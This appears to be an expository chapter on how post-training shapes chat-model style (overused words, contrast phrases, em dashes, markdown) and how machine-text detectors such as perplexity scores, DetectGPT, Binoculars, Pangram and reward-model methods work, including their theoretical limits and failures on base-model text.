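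Many of the words that chat models favour have become more common in scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain it, q. They compared this with the actual share, p, in two ways:

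r = p/q and δ = p − q

The ratio r is useful for finding rare words whose use has increased, and the gap δ for finding common ones. If the share of abstracts containing a word rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10 but the gap is 0.009. If the share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 but the gap is 0.1. "Delves" had a ratio of 28 and "underscores" had a ratio of 13.8. "Potential" had a gap of 0.052, so the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

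By these measures, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly all the 2021 words, such as "respiratory", concerned the subject of the research. Of the 2024 words, 379 were stylistic, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

Kobak and colleagues used these words to estimate how many abstracts a language model had processed. The share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common style words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of 291 rarer words, the excess was 13.6 points. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because an abstract edited by a model may contain none of these words. But the method also counts abstracts by authors who picked up the words from chatbots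 and now use them unaided.

The estimate also depends on how carefully authors revise. It was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the second group may use chatbots more, or native English speakers may be more likely to delete conspicuous words such as "delves".

### Human feedback as a possible cause

Kobak and colleagues' figures don't explain why chat models favour these words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) investigates possible causes for 21 such words. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in abstracts written by ChatGPT, so ordinary pretraining text is an unlikely source. They were also not especially common in any of the regional varieties of English that Juzek and Ward checked, which counts against a popular theory that ChatGPT learned "delve"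 from raters in countries such as Nigeria.

Juzek and Ward also measured how well Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base model predicted both about equally well, scoring 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's versions. The chat version predicted ChatGPT's versions clearly better, scoring 0.89 on them and 1.05 on the human abstracts. This suggests that the preference arises after pretraining, though other features of ChatGPT's prose could explain the difference.

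Their later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), had the base and chat versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the chat model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them significantly more often than the human-written second halves of the abstracts did.

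Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of about 100 words, matched for content and length. One version in each pair had many more of the words the chat model favoured, excluding notorious ones such as "delve". They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries where English is widely used, to resemble the workforce that rates answers for AI companies. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

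This result is significant in a simple test that treats every rating as independent. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, so the ratings may not be independent. The study's second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also estimates 52.4%, but its reported z value of 33.2 compares that share with zero instead of 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

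If the preference is real, training could magnify it. A split of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. With β = 0.05, the best RLHF policy would multiply the odds of the favoured version by e^1.92, or nearly 7. However, Juzek and Ward did not train a model on these choices. Participants also chose abstracts containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, although this word had the largest increase.

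There is therefore fairly strong evidence that post-training causes the overuse in Llama, but only weak evidence that raters' choices do. Llama's chat versions had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set this aside because they knew of no evidence that it contributes, but demonstrations written by chat models could easily pass on the overused words. Karouzos and colleagues note, for example, that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct include answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

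### One phrase at each stage of training

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, compared how often models used the Mandarin phrase "bushi X, ershi Y" ("not X, but Y") at different stages of training. Its English counterpart, "it's not X, it's Y", is also a well-known sign of chatbot writing. The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five families of open models and counted the Mandarin phrase in the answers. It was more frequent after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and more frequent again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version.

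The data used for DPO suggest the same thing. The share of answers containing the phrase was higher among chosen answers than among rejected ones, by 14.7% in the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and by 26.5% in those for OLMo 2. Three of five reward models also usually scored "not X, but Y" above the reordered "Y, not X", even where the answer did not need the contrast. One of the other two gave the reordered version higher scores.

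These increases start from a low level. Ten of the 12 open models (counting each training stage as a separate model) used the phrase less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, below the rate of 0.94 in a collection of human texts. Five commercial chat models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters. The cause of these higher rates is unknown because the developers have not released the earlier training stages of these models.

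The phrase is useful when it corrects something the reader might believe. "The problem is not the processor but the disk" helps someone who has just replaced the processor. Peng and colleagues examined 307 uses in the commercial models' answers and found that 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X. The figure for human writers was 33.3%, though from only 33 uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the uses in the models' answers, and the researchers then audited the labels.

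### Telling chat models apart

Chat models also write differently from one another. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. The classifier was trained on 10,000 answers from each model and correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new ones. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with four smaller open chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and with their base versions.

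They then altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Five large chat models | Four open chat models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
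| Layout marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Much of the information that distinguishes the models is in their choice of words, since it survives when the words are shuffled. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to refer to the request with phrases such as "based on the text". Translating the answers removes the original wording but hardly lowers the accuracy, so the models must also differ in what they mention and in what order. Each classifier was trained on altered texts, so the figures do not show how well one trained only on original answers would recognise a paraphrase.

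Classifiers can tell base models apart too, so pretraining also leaves traces, but fine-tuning can largely replace them with the style of whichever model wrote the demonstrations. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers by Llama's chat model and the other on answers by Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

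### Layout and length

The last row of results in the table covers markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks to mark headings, lists and bold text. Sun and colleagues kept these symbols and replaced everything else with "xxx". The classifier still identified the right chat model more than 70% of the time, but did little better than guessing for the base models, which mostly write plain text.

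SFT teaches the model to copy the layout of the demonstrations, and raters' preference for lists, headings and bold text can then strengthen the habit. Direct measurements are scarce, and one found the opposite. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B for ten essays each. The base model's essays contained 28 headings, lists and other layout marks in about 8,200 words, while the chat model's contained only 5 in about 9,200. In another of Freeburg's tests, the same chat model used layout marks at more than three times the rate it did in the first, so samples of this size are too small to show whether chat training increases or reduces their use.

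The SFT demonstrations also set the initial length of the answers. Preference training then tends to make them longer, as it did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, unless developers correct for it.

### Markers that fade

The em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence, may be the best-known sign of chatbot writing. Most keyboards have no key for it, but for a language model it is a token like any other, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out. The study reports a rise in em dashes in medRxiv preprints, medical papers released before peer review.

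Freeburg counted em dashes in 1,000-word essays by 12 chat models from five companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, but its later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, fewer than the average of 3.2 in eight published human essays. Layout marks fell from 6.3 per 1,000 words to none between the same two models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. Other companies' models had not shown the same drop by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 per 1,000 words, more than the older Claude Haiku 3.5, and Llama's chat models used none.

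Freeburg suggests that em dashes are a remnant of markdown, in which dashes often separate items, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses the habit. This would explain why some models keep using them when told to avoid markdown. But Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to test, because it can account for either a high or a low rate of em dashes.

Once readers associate a word with chatbots, raters may start to reject it. In Juzek and Ward's first study, participants preferred the abstract without the marked words when the other version had "delve" in its opening sentence. New preference data from such raters would make the word rarer. A list of telltale words compiled from one company's model in 2023 may therefore be of little use for the same company's model three years later, or for another company's model. Some habits persist even after they become notorious, though. The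 commercial models that used "not X, but Y" so often in Peng and colleagues' study were from 2026.

### Prompt and genre

Some of these differences might come from what the models were asked to write rather than from their training. "Tapestry" is a normal word in a novel, and an essay calls for more formal prose than a chat message does. The way a model is prompted can also affect its vocabulary. Llama's chat models appeared to overuse the word "continuation" because some of their texts began "Here is the continuation of the text".

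Genre matters for some features. The human essays in Freeburg's sample ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, a wider range than the 12 chat models had. Classifiers trained on one kind of text can also fail on another. When Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts written by the older GPT-3.5, the ones trained on chat models' text were right only 58% to 71% of the time, and the ones trained on base models' text did no better than guessing.

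The objection also weakens one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. Their chat models answered requests while their base models continued web pages, so the differences in accuracy (96.3% versus 87.3%) and in layout may partly reflect the task. But within each group, every model had the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain why the chat models differ from one another. Classifiers trained on answers to one set of prompts also identified which model wrote 88% to 99% of the answers to other sets. Asking the chat models for at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

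Instructions do reduce other habits. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without markdown, layout marks almost disappeared from all 12 models' essays. Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes fell from 9.1 to 0.2 per 1,000 words, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. In a separate test that banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words.

Differences in prompt and genre are least likely to explain the results of Reinhart and colleagues and of Juzek and Ward's second study, because in both, base and chat models continued the same human texts. Reinhart and colleagues gave the chat models a sample of the author's writing and instructions to match its style, but the models still tended towards dense, noun-heavy prose in many genres. These comparisons do not identify which part of post-training is responsible. To find out, Peng and colleagues propose training several models from the same SFT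 version, with preference pairs that differ only in whether they contain the phrase under study.

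## How detectors of machine-generated text work

A detector computes a score for a text and labels the text machine-generated if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means that fewer human texts are wrongly flagged but more machine texts are missed. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (called the AUC in Laubrock's study), which is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

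Most detectors are either likelihood methods or trained classifiers. Likelihood methods run the text through an existing language model and compute a score from the probabilities it gives to the tokens. Classifiers are networks trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Asking a chat model who wrote a text works much less well, at least with small models like those Laubrock tested.

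### Perplexity

The simplest likelihood score is the perplexity introduced earlier:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of 0.4 (the cube root of 0.064), so their perplexity is 2.5. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a geometric mean of 0.1 and a perplexity of 10. A detector with its threshold at 5 would classify the first text as machine-written and the second as human-written.

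The scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the text, which helps because a detector's user seldom knows which model that was. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, scored texts with models of many sizes. On text by GPT-4, average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.94 whether the scoring model had 125 million parameters or 6.7 billion. On text by the 125-million-parameter model, that same model reached 0.99, while the larger one reached 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The larger model predicts human text better and gives less probability to a weak model's prose.

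*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, attributes the low perplexity of machine text to overlap between the training data of the model that scores the text and the model that wrote it. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that such overlap made little difference.

Perplexity also depends on the request, which the detector does not see. After "1, 2, 3," the continuation "4, 5, 6" has a very low perplexity whoever writes it. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) give an example of high perplexity. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Capybaras and astrophysics rarely appear in the same sentence, so the answer's log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts, and a perplexity detector would classify it as human. Later methods therefore compare the tokens in a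 text with others that could have appeared in their place.

### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a passage x with slightly altered versions of itself. The program blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After about 100 repetitions, the program computes

d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃)

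where x̃ stands for the altered versions, and divides the result by the standard deviation of ln p(x̃). Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −120 and its altered versions average −128, with a standard deviation of 4. The score is 8/4 = 2, which suggests a machine. If the altered versions average −121, the score is 0.25, which suggests a person.

DetectGPT assumes that a model's own text lies near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes the text less likely. A small change to human text can raise or lower its probability, because people do not choose their words by the model's probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues show that d, the average drop in log-probability after small changes, approximates how sharply the log-probability curves downward around the passage. Researchers call such scores probability curvature. In detecting news articles generated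 by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

Scoring 100 versions of every passage is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, instead leave the passage as it is and ask, at each position, which other tokens the model might have chosen after the same preceding words:

d(x) = (ln p(x) − μ) / σ

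Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the program replaces every token with an independent draw from the model's predictions at that position. One pass through the model supplies all the probabilities. The test took 233 seconds, compared with about 22 hours for DetectGPT. Human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3. On text by ChatGPT and GPT-4, the test's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT.

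When the same model does the sampling and the scoring, μ is the negative entropy of its predictions, so the numerator is the passage's log-probability plus that entropy. An improbable token is therefore weaker evidence of a human author where the entropy is high.

The size of the scoring model matters more for curvature than for plain log-probability. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, DetectGPT's curvature score had an AUROC of 0.90 on GPT-4's text when computed with a 125-million-parameter model, and 0.71 with a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

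### The Binoculars ratio

Hans and colleagues' method, Binoculars, uses two closely related models, the base model Falcon-7B and its chat version. Writing p for the base model's probabilities and q for the chat version's, each given the preceding text:

log PPL = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln q(wₜ)

log X-PPL = −(1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) ln q(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The first quantity is the chat version's average surprise at the tokens in the text. The second, the cross-perplexity, sums over every token v in the vocabulary to give the average surprise the chat version would have had if the base model had chosen the token at each position. Human texts have a B of around 1, and Binoculars flags texts below 0.901. An odd subject raises both quantities because it makes every plausible next token harder to predict. The capybara text had a B of 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it, while DetectGPT classified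 it as human.

### Sharpened text and plainly sampled text

All these scores depend on how an author chooses tokens, as the four-word example used earlier to explain temperature shows. Suppose that at each of 100 positions a scoring model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The table gives the average results for four ways of choosing. For simplicity, the Binoculars ratio here uses one model instead of two, a variant that Hans and colleagues found competitive.

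| How the author chooses | Surprise per token (bits) | Perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT score | Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Model's probabilities at temperature 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.84 |
| Model's probabilities at temperature 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All four tokens equally often | 2.3 | 4.9 | −7.1 | 1.31 |

Chat models tend to write like the authors in the top two rows. Post-training concentrates their probability on fewer tokens, and Lin and colleagues found that most of these tokens are also a base model's first choice.

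A base model sampled at temperature 1 writes like the authors in the bottom two rows. If the same model scores the text, the curvature score averages zero, as it does for human text. If a different base model scores it, the average surprise is the writing model's entropy plus its KL divergence from the scoring model. When the writing model's entropy is at least as high as the scoring model's, this sum exceeds the scoring model's entropy, and the text tends to land on the human side of the threshold. Binoculars has the same weakness. For text sampled from Falcon-7B at temperature 1, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are equal on average, so B is close to 1.

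In *DMAP*, Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real text. Their method places each token on a line from 0 to 1, according to the total probability the scoring model gave to likelier tokens. In the four-word example, the second most likely token would fall between 0.44 and 0.77. Tokens sampled plainly from the scoring model spread evenly along the line. In text by ChatGPT and the chat version of Mistral 7B, tokens clustered near 0, the likely end. In text by Mistral's base version, they leaned towards 1, the unlikely end, as they did in human text.

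Earlier papers had nevertheless reported high accuracy on base models. Kempton and colleagues traced this to a software default. Most of the leading papers, including those on DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, had unintentionally used a default setting called top-k, which restricts sampling of each token to the 50 most likely options and so removes the tail of the distribution. The next table shows how the AUROC on news text by the base model Llama 3.1 8B changed when Kempton and colleagues switched top-k off.

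| Detector | 50 most likely tokens only | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Binoculars | 0.83 | 0.33 |

With plain sampling, all 27 combinations of three detectors, three base models and three kinds of text scored below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated the base model's text as more human than the human text. Reversing the detectors' rule would not solve the problem, because they would then label the chat models' text as human.

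Kempton and colleagues also investigated why chat models prefer likely tokens. They fine-tuned small base models on the same conversations, with replies written by people, by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, or by Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7. Only training on the replies sampled at 0.7 made a model overuse likely tokens, even without any adjustment to its own sampling. A model can thus learn the effect of a low temperature from the replies it is trained on. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which can sharpen the probabilities further.

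### Famous old texts

Likelihood methods also flag some famous texts written by humans. A famous text occurs many times in the training data, so a language model may have nearly memorized it and give each next word a high probability. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 well-known texts, and it wrongly flagged three as machine-generated. The US Constitution had the lowest, most machine-like score, at 0.76, and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech had 0.81.

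Dividing by the cross-perplexity helps with some of these texts. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" had a log-perplexity of 1.12, and one of his unreleased songs had 3.30, so a perplexity detector could easily label the first as machine-written and the second as human. Binoculars labelled both as human, with scores of 0.92 and 1.01. The correction is not enough when a text keeps using the model's most likely next token, because the log-perplexity then drops further than the cross-perplexity does.

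Hans and colleagues regard such verdicts as consistent with the score, because it measures whether a language model could plausibly have produced the text, and a model could well produce the Constitution. This interpretation might be useful for finding copied passages, but not for determining whether a person wrote the text.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to recognize machine-generated text from examples rather than using a fixed formula. Its developers collect texts with known authorship and adjust a network's weights to raise the probability it gives to the correct label. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the commercial detector GPTZero as such a classifier, trained on large collections of text by humans and several language models. The developers of Pangram, another commercial detector, have published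 more about its training.

The choice of examples determines what such a network learns. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the machine examples were essays, it could learn to tell them apart by subject. To avoid this, Pangram's developers use "mirror prompts", which ask a language model for a counterpart to each human text, on the same topic and of the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a prompt for a review that names the business, the star rating and the number of words. For a student essay, the developers first ask the model for a fitting title and then for an essay with that title. Pangram says it takes its human texts from 2021 or earlier, before chatbot output spread across the web.

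The two texts in most such pairs are easy to tell apart, and a classifier soon stops learning from them. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, therefore used hard negative mining, a search for difficult examples. They trained a first classifier on a modest set and ran it on a large pool of human texts. They then added the human texts it had wrongly flagged as machine-written to the training set, along with a machine-written mirror of each, and trained again. This concentrates the training on human writing that resembles a chatbot's, such as a stiff cover letter. It also avoids the prohibitive cost of generating mirrors for tens of millions of human texts.

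Pangram's finished classifier divides a document into segments, estimates the probability that each was machine-written, and combines these probabilities into an overall score and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). It requires a minimum number of words because longer texts give more precise results.

Nobody can fully explain why a detector reaches a particular verdict. Pangram's CEO, Max Spero, called its classifier a black box in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*. He thinks it picks up how a model organises a document, and that a language model's arguments on a topic fall within a much narrower range than people's. If he is right, the detector uses the loss of variety in meaning as well as the wording. This would also explain why it doesn't flag the Constitution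 just because the text is familiar, since its style is nothing like a chatbot's.

A classifier's main weakness is that it depends on which models supplied its machine-written training examples. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human, though it made no mistakes on the 100 human abstracts. A version released in May 2026 did much better, presumably because its training data included text by GPT-5.4. Pangram says its classifier usually copes with new models because they share much of their predecessors' style, but GPT-5.4 seems to have been an exception. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, say the newest version handles unfamiliar text better.

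Classifiers with different training can disagree about the same text. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI-written or mixed.

Mirror prompts are requests, which base models do not reliably carry out, so the machine examples presumably come almost entirely from chat models. Training on these examples teaches the network to separate chat-model prose from human prose, but does little to teach it how base-model text differs from human text.

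### A reward model as a detector

A reward model can detect chat-model text even though it wasn't built to do so. Reinforcement learning pushes a chat model towards answers that score highly, while people write without that pressure. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found that an ordinary reward model scored chat models' text above human text on the same subject. The reward score alone distinguished GPT-4's stories from people's with an AUROC of 92.8%, compared with 85.5% for average log-probability and 96.1% for Fast-DetectGPT.

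They then tuned the reward model for the task, using the same loss as in ordinary reward-model training but with the chat model's text as the "chosen" answer and the human text as the "rejected" one. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human text and trained the reward model to score these mixed texts in between. Writing L(a, b) for the reward-model loss with a chosen over b, the full training loss was

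L(machine, human) + β₁ L(mixed, human) + β₂ L(machine, mixed) + λ · (change in scores on old examples)

The last term keeps the reward model close to its original scores, so that it does not just memorise the style of the model that wrote the new examples. After tuning, the AUROC on GPT-4's stories was 98.8%. The reward model had only 500 million parameters. Its machine-written training examples were answers by ChatGPT, but it also worked on text by Claude, Llama and other chat models. Its weakest result was 74.5%, on news text by one of the six chat models in that test.

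The method relies on a by-product of post-training, which is that a model trained to please raters tends to write text that scores higher than a person's. A base model hasn't had this training, so there is no similar reason for its text to score higher.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. For any yes-or-no property of a text, the share of machine texts that have it may differ from the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest such difference for any property. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

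"The detector flags it" is itself such a property, so a detector's hit rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible hit rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the limit on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than guessing. With a TV of 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995. But accusing someone of cheating requires more than a good AUROC. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

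Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely. They estimated the total variation distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it shrank as the models grew. Estimating this distance for whole texts is impractical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of the information in the wording. They also tested only base models. Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test, and suggested that RLHF might further weaken the link between a model's ability and how closely its text resembles human text.

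### Longer texts and repeated samples

The bound applies to a single sample, and a detector often has more to go on. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, consider a detector that sees n independent samples by the same author, such as many posts from one social media account. Unless the two distributions are identical, the TV between sets of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε is of the order of

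(1/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − ε))

where TV is the distance for one sample. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples.

Suppose 55% of a chatbot's posts end with a question, compared with 45% of posts by people. The total variation distance (TV) for this feature is 0.1, and judging by a single post gives an AUROC of 0.55. Counting how many posts from the same source end with a question raises the AUROC to about 0.92 with 100 posts and above 0.99 with 400.

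A longer text can help a detector in the same way as more samples, because each further sentence adds evidence. But a teacher with one short essay cannot collect 400 more, and an author who uses a chatbot only occasionally does not supply samples from a single distribution. The theorem also describes the best possible detector, so it shows that the information is present in the text but does not show that existing detectors can extract it. The best possible detector compares the exact probability of the text under human writing with its exact probability under the machine. Nobody knows the first probability, and outsiders do not know the second for many commercial models.

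### Training aims and the distance from human text

Pretraining works directly against detection, because it lowers the KL divergence of human text from the model. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects this divergence, D, to the total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

with D in nats. The divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. If a base model were so good that each token added only 0.001 nats, the TV would be at most 0.1 for a text of 20 tokens and at most 0.5 for one of 500. Real base models are further from human text than that, but every improvement in next-token prediction tightens the limit, provided that the user samples at temperature 1.

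Post-training has no such aim. It moves the model towards demonstrations and high reward scores. If developers use a KL penalty, it keeps the model close to the reference model, not to human writing. In the earlier example of a reward that slightly favoured the opening "Certainly!", the best policy used it in 60% of answers, up from 1%. If people open 1% of their answers that way, this habit alone makes the TV at least 0.59, so the upper limit on a detector's AUROC for a single answer is at least 0.92.

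## Detection rates for base and chat models compared

The two leading commercial detectors flag most text from open chat models but miss most text from the matching base models. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by having both versions continue the same human-written openings.

### Continuing the same openings

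The openings came from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces, with 100 texts from each genre. Nearly all the texts date from before ChatGPT's release, so people almost certainly wrote them. The comparison covered eight chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Olmo 3.

Anand and colleagues gave each base model the first 75 to 100 tokens of a human-written text, in most genres after a line such as "The following is a short story." They asked each chat model, in its own chat template, to write a text on the same subject that began with the first 50 or so tokens of the original. They removed the shared opening before running the detectors. They kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human original's, because detectors tend to do better on longer texts.

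Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. These two detectors were also the most accurate of the seven at telling human text from chat-model text, labelling 98.2% and 90.9% of texts correctly. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, was right 89.7% of the time but tended to label texts as machine-written, including human ones. The less accurate detectors mostly showed smaller or less consistent differences between base and chat text.

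Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag chat text more often than base text. Anand and colleagues consider it unreliable here because it also flagged more human texts than the better detectors did. The sampling settings may have contributed to the result by making base text easier to detect. At each step, the program drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. A 400-token text sampled without this cutoff could contain about 20 tokens from the remaining 5%, but these texts contained none. Kempton and colleagues showed that cutting off unlikely tokens makes base text much easier for likelihood methods to detect. It is unclear whether top-k, the default setting that caused this problem in earlier papers, was also active, because Anand and colleagues describe it once as disabled and once as left at its default.

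Filtering may also have lowered the base models' detection rates. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify base-model texts that had broken down, and removed them. They consider this conservative, because a detector might label nonsense as human just because it doesn't resemble a chatbot's prose. But a detector might also flag endlessly repetitive text as AI-written, and the filter would remove that text too.

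The difference in prompts is a more serious complication, because asking a model for an essay may produce more formal prose than having it continue an unfinished one. To check this, Anand and colleagues gave three chat models the same raw text as their base models. The chat models' detection rate was still higher, by 30.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt therefore seems to explain part of the difference, perhaps a large part for Qwen. However, chat models write much worse when they have to continue raw text, which weakens this check.

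The base models' texts passed as human but were rated lower in quality than the chat models'. In a separate comparison of 50 sets of continuations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the chat model's text about 97% of the time for relevance to the task and 94% for fluency.

### Overlap with older human text

Anand and colleagues also compared the texts without using a detector, by measuring how much of their wording already existed in a large collection of older writing. The collection holds about 600 billion tokens of web pages, Reddit posts, books, news and scientific papers, almost all from before 2023. For each word in a text, a program finds the longest run of words that starts there and occurs word for word somewhere in the collection. If ℓᵢ is the length of the run starting at word i, the overlap density of a text with N words is

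ρ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Suppose the longest parts of the sentence "The town moved its market" that appear in the collection are "the town moved" and "moved its market". The longest matching runs starting at each of the five words are then 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1 words long, so the density is their average, 11/5 = 2.2. A related measure, coverage, is the share of a text's words that lie in matching runs of at least ten words.

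| Genre | Density: human | Density: base | Density: chat | Coverage: human | Coverage: base | Coverage: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

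Human text overlapped most with the collection and chat text least, in every genre and on both measures. But base-model text scored closer to chat text than to human text. For density, it already showed 57% to 86% of the drop from human to chat text, depending on the genre.

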